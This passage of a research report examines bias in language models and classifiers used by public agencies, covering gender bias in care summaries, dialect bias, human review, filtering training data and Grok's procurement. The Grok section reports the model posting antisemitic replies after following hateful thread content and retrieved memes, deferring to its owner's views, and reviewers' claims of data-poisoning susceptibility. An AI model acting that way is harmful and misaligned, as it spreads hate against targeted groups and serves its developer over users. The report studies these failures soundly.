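| BART | 6,735 | 6,734 | 1,608 | 1,704 |
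| T5 | 5,568 | 5,640 | 1,426 | 1,379 |

Only Gemma's differences in the table are statistically significant. It used about 5% more physical-health words and 8% more mental-health words for men than for women. The gaps are modest on average, but individual pairs could differ a lot. In one, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and an otherwise identical woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. The models almost never invented a diagnosis (18 cases in about 1.6 million chances), so Gemma's bias came mainly from leaving out women's problems.

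BART and T5 differed by gender in some words and in tone, while Llama 3 showed no significant difference in words, themes or tone. Llama 3 had also prepared the texts, which could conceivably have helped it, but it also showed no significant difference on about 400 synthetic case notes. Rickman cites other work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so a council can't assume that a model that shows no bias on one task will show none on another. Finding no bias also seems to be rare. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, found that 15 of 16 studies of gender in medical language models reported bias.

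Gemma's summaries of women were more positive than those of men, which could disadvantage women in a care office, because people get help when their records describe serious problems. On a social-media platform, the same difference might look like bias in women's favour, so the usual way of measuring tone could have been misleading. Rickman also had to discard one sentiment classifier because it gave the original texts different scores when only the gender changed. An agency that buys sentiment analysis to sort people's posts has good reason to run the same check.

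Rickman did not examine whether Gemma's bias came from social-media posts, other web pages or later training, or whether its summaries affected any decisions. The study therefore establishes bias in the model's output and a plausible way for that bias to affect care.

### Judging people by their dialect

The best-known evidence that models treat people differently because of how they write comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers adapted a sociolinguistics experiment in which people judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They gave 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a tweet in either African American English or standard American English and asked about its writer, without mentioning race. One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations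 that had the same meaning. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to various words after each tweet. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.4% after the African American English version and 0.2% after the other version, the model associated the dialect with laziness. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". White Americans had often chosen these words to describe Black people in surveys in the 1930s.

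The researchers then had the models make hypothetical decisions about speakers. All the models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In one test, the speaker was accused of an unspecified crime, and the researchers counted how often a model rated "convicted" as more probable than "acquitted". In another, the speaker had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose between a life sentence and a death sentence.

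| Outcome | African American English (%) | Standard American English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7 | 62.1 |
| Death sentence | 27.7 | 22.8 |

Per 1,000 imaginary defendants, that is 66 more convictions and 49 more death sentences. The difference in convictions appeared in every model tested, and the difference in death sentences appeared in all but T5. But old and small models contributed most of the data, so the percentages are a poor estimate of what GPT-4 alone would do. The task was also very artificial, since the only evidence in each trial was a tweet and no court decides cases by comparing the probabilities of two words. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are constructed but point out that companies already use AI to screen job applicants' social-media posts, which is much closer to the experiment.

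This bias can be hard to see in a model's ordinary output. Unlike its predecessor GPT-3, GPT-3.5 was trained on people's ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' explicit statements about African Americans rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, but the favourability of their associations with the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more bias against its speakers. The housing office's test of changing the name at the bottom of a message would therefore miss the problem. The office would have to rewrite the message in another dialect and compare the scores.

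Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the models learned this bias from web collections such as C4 and WebText, which contain stereotypes about the dialect, including mocking imitations of it. They add that developers filter out open racism and train models to avoid it, but nobody removes the subtler kind. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers did not retrain a model without the imitations or measure how many of them came from social platforms.

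A shortage of ordinary text in the dialect could also be to blame. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work that found African American English in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. If mocking posts are the cause, a platform could help by labelling them so that developers can leave them out. If the problem is scarcity, developers need more everyday posts by people who speak the dialect, and a careless filter will worsen the shortage.

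Tests in 2026 suggest that the problem persists in newer models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* extended the method to judgements about housing and to two varieties of English spoken in Nigeria. It found bias related both to the speakers' race and to the prestige of the variety. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models compared the writers of equivalent tweets in pairs than when they rated each writer separately. A model that scores each housing application separately may therefore treat dialects more equally than one that decides which of two applicants should come first.

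### Why public decisions are different

People cannot choose which border agency or housing office handles their case. In February 2026, the US government approved a USCIS plan to collect social-media account names from people applying to change their immigration status, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Will Collect Social Media Handles from Legal Immigrants* (2026). Applicants who object can presumably avoid giving their account names only by not applying.

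Public bodies also tend to buy the same products. Vice describes Babel X as sold widely across the US government, and Zignal's customers have included the Secret Service and the Department of Defense. Sharing a classifier can concentrate errors on the same people. Suppose five offices each use a different classifier with a false positive rate of 2% and independent errors. About 10% of harmless people would get at least one false flag, but almost nobody would get five. If all five offices use the same classifier with the same settings and the same text, only 2% get a false flag, but they get one from every office and can't turn to another for a different result. If the classifier is biased against a dialect, a disproportionate share of those people will be speakers of that dialect.

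A public body also owes people reasons for its decisions and a way to appeal them, and classifiers make both harder to provide. A traveller told only that a post scored 0.83 doesn't know what to dispute. The NexisXplore entry lists an appeal process, but people who don't know that officers used the tool are unlikely to challenge its output. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* reports that DHS did not tell people or their lawyers whether it had used AI. DHS listed an appeal process as "not applicable" for a new airport-screening tool called Answer Engine, although a policy lawyer told FedScoop that its use could lead to someone being stopped from travelling.

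### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Agencies often reply that a person checks the classifier's output. CBP states that officers review every NexisXplore result and never rely on it alone. If reviewers in the example of a million posts dismissed 90% of the false flags and kept every real threat, only 999 false flags would remain, and precision would rise from 8.3% to 47%. But checking all 10,890 flags at two minutes each would take one person about nine weeks.

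But reviewing all posts equally well would not close the gap between dialects. Speakers of the dialect would still have 1,998 false flags per million posts, twice as many as everyone else. To narrow the gap, reviewers would have to be better at recognising harmless posts in the dialect than in other English. Sap and colleagues' experiment with crowd workers suggests that many people are worse at recognising them, though telling reviewers the likely dialect might help.

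Reviewers may also trust the software too much. Just Security, a law and policy website, calls people's tendency to defer to automated output "well-documented". Hendrix describes a raid in which Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app used by ICE, misidentified a woman twice. ICE had called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, and an officer who believes that has little reason to check them. This is a single case and involves faces rather than posts, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

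Review works least well when the error is an omission. A care manager who reads that a woman is "independent" cannot see from the summary that Gemma left out her poor mobility. Checking the full notes would reveal this but use up the time the summary was meant to save. Rickman expects face-to-face assessments to correct some first impressions but thinks it "optimistic" to assume they will correct all of them. Similarly, if a classifier misses a real threat, the post never reaches a reviewer.

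Agencies may test a tool less when they promise that a person will review its output. Just Security reports that DHS had classed some tools as not affecting rights for this reason. The current definition of "high-impact" allows a similar argument, because an agency can say that its staff, not the tool, provide the principal basis for a decision. DHS used this reasoning for ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE officers find addresses for enforcement.

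None of this measures how often reviewers in these agencies correct a classifier. An agency could find out by giving a random sample of flagged and unflagged posts to people who know the relevant dialects, without telling them what the classifier or the first reviewer decided. Comparing their answers with the original decisions for each group would show which classifier errors the first reviewers caught, which they missed and which new errors they added.

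## Grok: a model trained partly on X posts and sold to the US government

Outsiders can rarely tell which platform's posts went into a tool that a public body uses. Grok is an exception. It is a chatbot on X and also a family of language models, and its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, both owns X and sells Grok to US agencies. (Musk merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and it now calls itself SpaceXAI.)

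In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on X. Six days later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The replies are weaker evidence than they seem for the risk of governments buying models trained on a platform where users behave badly. Critics have treated the episode as a warning about that risk, which may be a fair worry about Grok.

### How X posts reach Grok

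xAI gave its most detailed account of Grok's training data in a form that EU law requires. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists X posts among the model's text, X images among its more than one billion pictures, and clips from X videos among its audio and video. The text comes to more than 10 trillion tokens. The form asks only for broad size bands, though, so nobody outside the company can tell whether X supplied a thousandth of the text or a tenth.

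Even a thousandth would be 10 billion tokens, about 200 times as much as any of the Reddit corpora that Feng and colleagues used to shift RoBERTa's political leaning. But they trained RoBERTa on nothing else at that stage, whereas xAI mixed its X posts with a vast amount of other text, so the effect could be much smaller. xAI says it filters its data for quality and safety, but does not say what it counts as unsafe. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is vaguer, describing the pretraining data as public, internally generated or covered by the necessary rights, without naming X.

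X says on its help page that it may share users' public posts and profiles, along with data on reposts and other engagement, with xAI to train and fine-tune Grok. X does this by default, though the Swiss data-protection authority, FDPIC, notes that users have been able to opt out since July 2024.

Grok can also search public posts while it is answering a question. It could repeat a false rumour about an ethnic group within hours of someone posting it, though deleting the post would stop this. If xAI collects the rumour for training, the rumour has no effect until the next model comes out, perhaps months later, and deleting the post by then does not change the model. The opt-out covers only training, so a user who also wants to keep posts out of Grok's live answers has to make the account private.

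### The July 2025 replies

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI changed Grok's published system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation, over the 4 July weekend. The new version told Grok to assume that the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

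On 8 July a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". In replies about the account, Grok said that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It approvingly described rounding people up and sending them to camps, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took the chatbot offline for a time, and the posts disappeared.

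xAI's apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. The update contained old code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The company called the fault "independent of the underlying language model".

Willison (2025) reproduces a longer explanation from xAI. Its engineers ran ablations (removing parts of a system to see which of them cause a behaviour) and traced the problem to three instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that together they led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

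xAI removed the old code and rewrote the instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the new version, which tells Grok to look for sources from all sides on controversial questions. It also tells Grok to assume that viewpoints from "media and X users" are biased, where the earlier wording had mentioned only the media. Grok could still make politically incorrect claims if it had good empirical evidence for them.

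### Was training data the cause?

The July replies could have come from Grok's pretraining data, its later training, its instructions, or posts included in its input when it answered. The evidence is strongest for a combination of the last two. The replies came during a change to the code around Grok, and xAI says the same model ran without that code before and after. xAI had a strong incentive to blame old code that was active for 16 hours rather than a model it was about to sell. The Decoder called the explanation a flimsy excuse and pointed to Musk's wish to build his own politics into Grok. Both accounts treat instructions as the main cause and differ mostly on who chose them and why.

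Outside tests also show how much instructions affect Grok's answers. *The New York Times* asked Grok the same political questions under successive sets of instructions. The Decoder reports that by 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion, presumably because of what it learned in training, which a few lines of text could not easily override.

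The clearest case of harm from retrieved text came a week later, when users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison, the model has no surname, so it searched the internet, found a viral meme about the earlier July replies and answered "MechaHitler".

Later training may also have contributed. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please", and developers mainly use fine-tuning to shape how readily a model complies. Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, although The Decoder points out that its instructions didn't call for this. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company. That habit must have come from some form of training, but it doesn't look like one learned from hateful posts.

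On 21 June, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train Grok on. Czopek found that the responses included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had killed millions of people. xAI does not seem to have said whether it used them. They are unlikely to explain Grok's July replies, because those came only 17 days later from Grok 3, a model already in service.

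One of Grok's replies used "every damn time", a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme about surnames. Unless Grok copied the phrase from the thread, it probably learned it in pretraining. But the meme circulates well beyond X, and any model trained on a large crawl of the web was probably trained on examples of it. Only xAI can find out what X posts contributed, because that would require training a copy of Grok without them and giving it the same instructions and thread.

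The July replies are therefore mainly a case of platform posts influencing a model as it answers. Removing hateful posts from Grok's pretraining data would probably not have prevented those replies, since some of the posts that mattered were in the same thread. The replies also tell a public body little about Grok as a classifier. If the housing office gave Grok a fixed prompt, one message at a time and no access to search, Grok would have no hostile thread to imitate. The office would still have to worry about bias from pretraining, which the July replies do not measure.

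### From a defence contract to a 42-cent offer

Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had declined to pursue Grok, according to unnamed officials in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Its objections included that the sources of Grok's training data were difficult to track, that its safeguards were weak, and that xAI had done too little to find vulnerabilities by attacking its own system. The National Security Agency had also reviewed several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with some others, such as Anthropic's Claude.

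The same Pentagon office announced the $200 million contract on 14 July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received awards of the same size (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). In the same week, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon in September. Her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025) quotes a former contracting official who said the xAI award "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months.

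The July replies seem to have lost xAI a civilian deal, though only briefly. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not xAI. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* relays a *Wired* report in which two sources said they believed GSA had dropped a planned deal because of the antisemitic output. GSA said only that a model's absence was not a final decision. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, had said staff were still measuring Grok 3 and 4 and would take the results to a safety board.

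Later that month, Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, wrote to colleagues that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH" (the White House). *Wired* published the email, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes it. The email suggests that the timetable did not depend only on the test results, though it doesn't prove that anyone skipped the safety board.

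On 25 September GSA announced that federal agencies could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 per agency until March 2027, with xAI engineers to help install them. OpenAI's equivalent offer cost $1. xAI presumably hopes to sell agencies more later, since the agreement also lets them upgrade to fuller subscriptions with higher usage limits. At these prices an agency has almost no financial reason to compare products carefully, and a formal test of error rates by group would cost far more than the model.

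### Warnings in 2026, and a wider rollout

By early 2026 some government staff were objecting to Grok. The *Journal* reported that a GSA team had sent senior officials a study of Grok's safety problems. The study found that Grok's failures showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases. GSA had kept Grok off USAi, its site where federal employees try out models, largely for safety reasons. People familiar with the matter said that Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, resigned partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought. His team had circulated memos about Grok.

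People who had reviewed Grok for the government said that it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which manipulated or inaccurate material corrupts the data a model learns from. X is an obvious place to plant such material because anyone can post there. This warning is the most relevant evidence in the Grok case for a link between platform and model, but it comes from anonymous sources, with no published method or figures, and they did not say that the weakness came from X. Manipulators could also influence Grok faster through live search than by waiting for the next training run.

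Officials defended the purchases. Gruenbaum said that GSA had put xAI through a "comprehensive internal review process", and the Pentagon called xAI a "national champion". Some officials had also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, a trait that is useful in war games but can be a fault in other tasks.

Contract terms seem to have influenced the Pentagon's choice of suppliers more than any test of bias. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government cut it off in February 2026. xAI accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow every lawful use. A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon's action against Anthropic was illegal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

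Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site, on 31 August 2026. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, said more than 1.7 million of its three million personnel had used the site by then. *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, the December 2025 announcement of the agreement, promised users "real‑time global insights from the X platform". Officials did not repeat that promise when Grok launched on the site. If the military version searches X, staff will be exposed to the kind of problem that xAI had to fix in 2025.

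### Does any agency use Grok as a classifier?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a US agency using Grok to classify posts, messages or people. The Pentagon's examples of uses for Grok are supply-chain management and market research for purchasing staff. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) reports that Musk reposted a claim that Grok helps to power America.gov, a federal website launched in September. A chatbot that answers the public's questions can mislead people, but it does not necessarily classify them.

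Military targeting is the most serious government use of Grok and the closest to the classifiers this report covers. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath that Grok was in use within Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme. Terra Daily's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story, quotes Stanley as saying that Maven helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Choosing targets involves classification of some kind, but the story does not explain what Grok did there. Claude was Maven's original model and was still in use for the war in March. Stanley made his statement in a pollution lawsuit, in support of keeping the power on at an xAI data centre, so he had good reason to stress how much the military needed Grok.

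The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because they could go unnoticed outside the office where they happen. For example, a purchasing officer could use Grok as a prompted classifier by pasting the names of 20 suppliers into GenAI.mil and asking which ones look risky.

### Federal rules on "unbiased" AI

The federal government has a rule against buying biased language models. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking, accurate and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office followed it on 11 December with a memo to agencies, M-26-04. According to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), the memo requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and behave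 as "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

The order is aimed at political slant, which is not the kind of bias that matters most to the housing office. A model could give even-handed answers about tax policy and still flag harmless messages in African American English at twice the usual rate. The memo does not specify which tests a vendor must run, so the vendor need not check for that disparity.

Vendors must tell agencies about inappropriate uses, give users a way to report bad output, and supply a model, system or data card, which is a short document describing how the product works and what its limits are. However, the memo does not require vendors to say where the training data came from, and it lets a vendor supply only one kind of card. xAI could therefore sell Grok to an agency without saying how much of its training text came from X, or whether any did. The EU form gives more detail, but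 it doesn't give X's share of the text either.

Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for stricter rules, has two main complaints. The first is that vendors assess themselves. An earlier budget-office memo required independent evaluation of AI purchases, but M-26-04 does not mention independent evaluation for language models, and GSA has said that USAi has no guardrails beyond those the developers provide. Self-assessment is a particular problem with political neutrality, because scores on tests like the Political Compass depend heavily on how the questions are asked. A vendor could try several wordings and report the most favourable score.

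Hickok also objects that the memo requires agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". GSA's agreement with xAI predates the memo by eleven weeks and runs until March 2027. xAI eventually published a model card for Grok 4, in which it acknowledged political bias but said little about reducing it. According to Hickok, the card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

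### The case for and against buying Grok

A coalition of more than 30 advocacy groups, led by Public Citizen, has asked the budget office to bar Grok under the government's own rules, and Branch (2025) sets out its case in *The US Government’s Use of Elon Musk’s Grok AI*. Grok has repeatedly produced antisemitic and false content, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in Senate testimony that its antisemitic answers were the type of behaviour the order was meant to prevent. Public Citizen's *GSA’s Grok Agreement Invites Chaos, Bias, and National Security Risks* says Kratsios testified that Grok itself violates the order, but the words Branch quotes concern particular answers, not the product. Branch also blames "poor trollish training data", which is plausible, but the July incident does not establish it.

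xAI's defence is that it found the fault within days, removed it and published its instructions for anyone to inspect. A company employee, Katie Miller, promoted Grok as the "only truth-seeking AI" on offer to the government. The administration argues that offering several companies' models saves money and keeps agencies from depending on one supplier. These are reasonable points about purchasing, but none of them is a measurement of bias.

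The disagreement depends largely on what an agency receives. xAI (2025) promises "parity" between its commercial and government models, so agencies should get much the same underlying model as everyone else. They would not necessarily get the code and instructions behind the X chatbot. If xAI is right that those caused the July replies, the most notorious evidence against Grok may not apply to the government's version. The GSA team's finding is harder to dismiss because it concerns how Grok behaves with few safeguards, and an agency that builds its own tool might use it that way. Neither xAI nor GSA appears to have published test results for the government version that would show whether the problem remains or which groups it affects.

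## Removing harmful posts before training: benefits, errors and costs

Many developers, including xAI, say little about what they filter out of their training data. Deleting harmful posts is the most obvious way to stop a model from learning from them. In one experiment, deletion made a small model less prone to stereotypes, but in others, models trained on little toxic text were worse at recognising it. That weakness matters more in a classifier that screens for abuse than in a chatbot.

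### How a toxicity filter works

The simplest toxicity filter deletes every sentence that contains a word on a list, whatever the sentence means. One common list, the Shutterstock list, consists mostly of sexual words, so it can remove sex education along with pornography. This list was used to filter C4, a large corpus of web pages.

Other filters, including Dolma's, are classifiers that delete every sentence scoring above a threshold. A classifier can partly account for context, but it also inherits the faults of the labelled examples it was trained on.

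*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports to see how developers filter harmful text. Newer reports tend to disclose less than those from a few years earlier. The report on Google's Gemma discloses little more than that the developers used rules and classifiers, and those on GPT-4, Claude and Grok-2 do not mention such filtering.

The two researchers also ran seven filters on samples of web pages from 2024. One was a refined version of the Hatebase list, whose five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white", which are harmless in most sentences. The classifiers often disagreed. Dolma's hate filter flagged 2,649 sentences and a program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check caught only 36% of the sentences Dolma's filter flagged. Two developers using different filters could therefore remove largely different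 sentences and both truthfully say that they had removed toxic text.

Quality filters are a poor substitute for toxicity filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality filter to select pages like those in OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. The filter discarded 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged. The share of flagged sentences in the remaining text therefore rose by about a quarter.

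### Does removing toxic text reduce bias?

The most direct evidence for removal comes from *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026). The researchers trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, transcribed speech and other text. Existing classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences toxic or hateful. They trained one model on the full corpus, one without the toxic sentences, and one without an equal number of harmless sentences.

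The bias test used pairs of sentences in which one version expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. Removing the toxic sentences lowered the score significantly and slightly reduced the model's general language ability. Removing harmless sentences reduced that ability by about as much but did not lower the score as much, so the toxic text must have caused some of the bias.

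Trhlik and colleagues also had a much larger model, Llama 3.3, rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. This lowered bias surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting may have added Llama's own biases to the corpus. Another possibility is that the stereotypes were more in the meaning than the wording, so a model would learn much the same association from a polite version as from a rude one.

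Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word also clearly reduced bias, though it made the corpus 59% larger. Duplicating random sentences instead had only a small effect. Randomly swapping references to both race and gender worked better than adding gender-swapped copies and slightly improved the model's language ability.

These tests measure stereotypes in small models, and the researchers note that such scores correlate only weakly with bias in practical tasks. They did not build a classifier from any of the models. Feng and colleagues' partisan corpora still passed bias on to models after hate speech was filtered out, so removing harmful posts can reduce bias without eliminating it.

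### Junk posts from X

Posts that are not hateful can also damage a model. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether trivial, attention-seeking posts from X make models worse at reasoning. They used two separate definitions of junk to select posts from a collection of one million written between 2021 and 2023.

The engagement definition uses only a post's length and popularity. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the content definition, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by quality. Junk included conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait, and the better posts served as controls. The model's labels agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

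The researchers continued the pretraining of four models on either junk or control posts, with the same amount of text in each condition. For the engagement definition, that was only about 1.2 million tokens. They then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. The results for Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, were:

| Test | No X posts | Control, by engagement | Junk, by engagement | Control, by content | Junk, by content |
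|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, reasoning step by step (% correct) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Finding information in long texts (score) | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Following harmful instructions (risk score, lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

Short, popular posts did the most damage. In 84% of its failures on the science questions, the model answered without reasoning first. The safety results are harder to interpret because the control posts raised the risk too. When junk was defined by content, it raised the risk hardly any more than the control posts did, so almost all the extra risk came from training on X posts of either kind.

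A post's popularity mattered separately from its length. Xing and colleagues found that junk selected by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points relative to controls, while junk selected by length alone lowered it by 10.0 points. Length mattered more for long texts. A scraper that copies only the words of a post loses the engagement counts, so a platform is better placed to filter by popularity.

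The researchers could repair only part of the damage. They fine-tuned the engagement-junk model on 50,000 instruction examples, ten times as many as before, and also tried further pretraining on clean web text. The best repaired models narrowed the gap with the original from 20.0 to 17.3 points on the science questions, from 22.9 to 9 on long texts and from 27.4 to 17.4 on safety. The repair therefore reversed more than half of the loss on long texts but very little of the loss in reasoning. Not all of the remaining gap is due to junk, since the control posts had also lowered the model's score on the science questions by about five points.

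During this stage, the models read only posts from X, which is far from how developers normally use such posts. When 20% of the posts were controls, junk defined by content no longer lowered the science score. Junk defined by engagement still lowered it, but to 64.1 rather than 57.2. A few viral posts among trillions of tokens may do no measurable harm.

This evidence supports removing junk posts, which requires a different filter from removing toxic ones. A toxicity filter would presumably let through most short, popular jokes, and a filter for viral posts would miss a long racist essay with no likes. Xing and colleagues did not test whether junk made the models less accurate or less fair as classifiers.

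### Adding 4chan text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model may be easier to control if it has seen some toxic text. Their explanation concerns how models store concepts. In a model's internal vectors, a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a particular direction. Because a model has more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. The researchers define a concept's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

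$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of concept *i*, scaled to a length of 1. Each overlap is therefore a cosine similarity, as in CLIP, but without any minus sign. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with medical vocabulary, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from medical vocabulary. With an overlap of 0.2, the same push moves it only 2 units away from medical vocabulary.

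In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones. Adding examples of the rare patterns made them less entangled. Li and colleagues reasoned that adding toxic examples to a filtered corpus, where toxicity is rare, would likewise make toxicity less entangled.

To test this, the researchers pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on the same clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% of the data. They then applied several methods for making a finished model less toxic. One of these, steering, finds the direction associated with toxicity in the internal values of selected parts of the model, and shifts those values away from it as the model writes.

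The next table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, assigned them to the models' continuations of prompts about minorities and other groups. Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better for both measures.

| Method applied after pretraining | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
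|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Before any later treatment, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. But after each treatment, the model was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The benefit was largest with steering and very small with fine-tuning on example answers. With more than 10% 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again but were still less toxic than the steered clean model.

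The score of 2.6 overstates the benefit, because strong steering badly damaged that model's ability to predict ordinary text. Comparing models with similar losses is fairer, and the 4chan model's advantage is still large. With medium steering, it had a toxicity of 8.2 and a loss of 2.85, while the clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.8, with a loss of 2.88.

These results come from a model that is very small by current standards, and 10% is far more 4chan text than any normal corpus contains. The researchers say developers should find the right amount by experiment. The approach also depends on someone applying the later steering step. An office that downloaded the 4chan model and used it without steering would have the more toxic of the two models.

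Besides scoring what the models wrote, Li and colleagues tested how well they recognised toxicity. Models trained on a larger share of 4chan text were more accurate when asked whether statements were toxic. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal numbers were also about one percentage point more accurate, on average, for the model with 25% 4chan text than for the clean one. Li and colleagues did not report error rates by group, so a model that recognised more abuse might also have flagged more harmless posts about some minorities.

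Li and colleagues' experiment is consistent with Trhlik and colleagues' finding, which came from models measured straight after pretraining. At that point, toxic text made Li and colleagues' model worse too. Its later effect depends on what the developer does after pretraining.

### The argument for documenting instead of deleting

The developers of the Pile, an open corpus released in 2020, had objected to removal on broader grounds, calling it "unproductive" to tackle harmful output by changing the training data. They argued that a person can understand a racist text and reject it, and that models will need to learn to do the same. They preferred documenting troubling content to eliminating it, because which data is appropriate depends on the model's purpose. They also conceded that the technology of the time was not good enough, and they left some material out.

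Methods for shaping a finished model have improved much since then, and the 4chan experiment supports the prediction that a model can benefit from training on text it should not imitate. But the comparison with a human reader suits a chatbot better than a classifier. Developers can train a chatbot to recognise a slur and not use it. If a classifier has learned that the word "gay" often appears near insults, that association can directly affect its score, with no separate step to screen it out.

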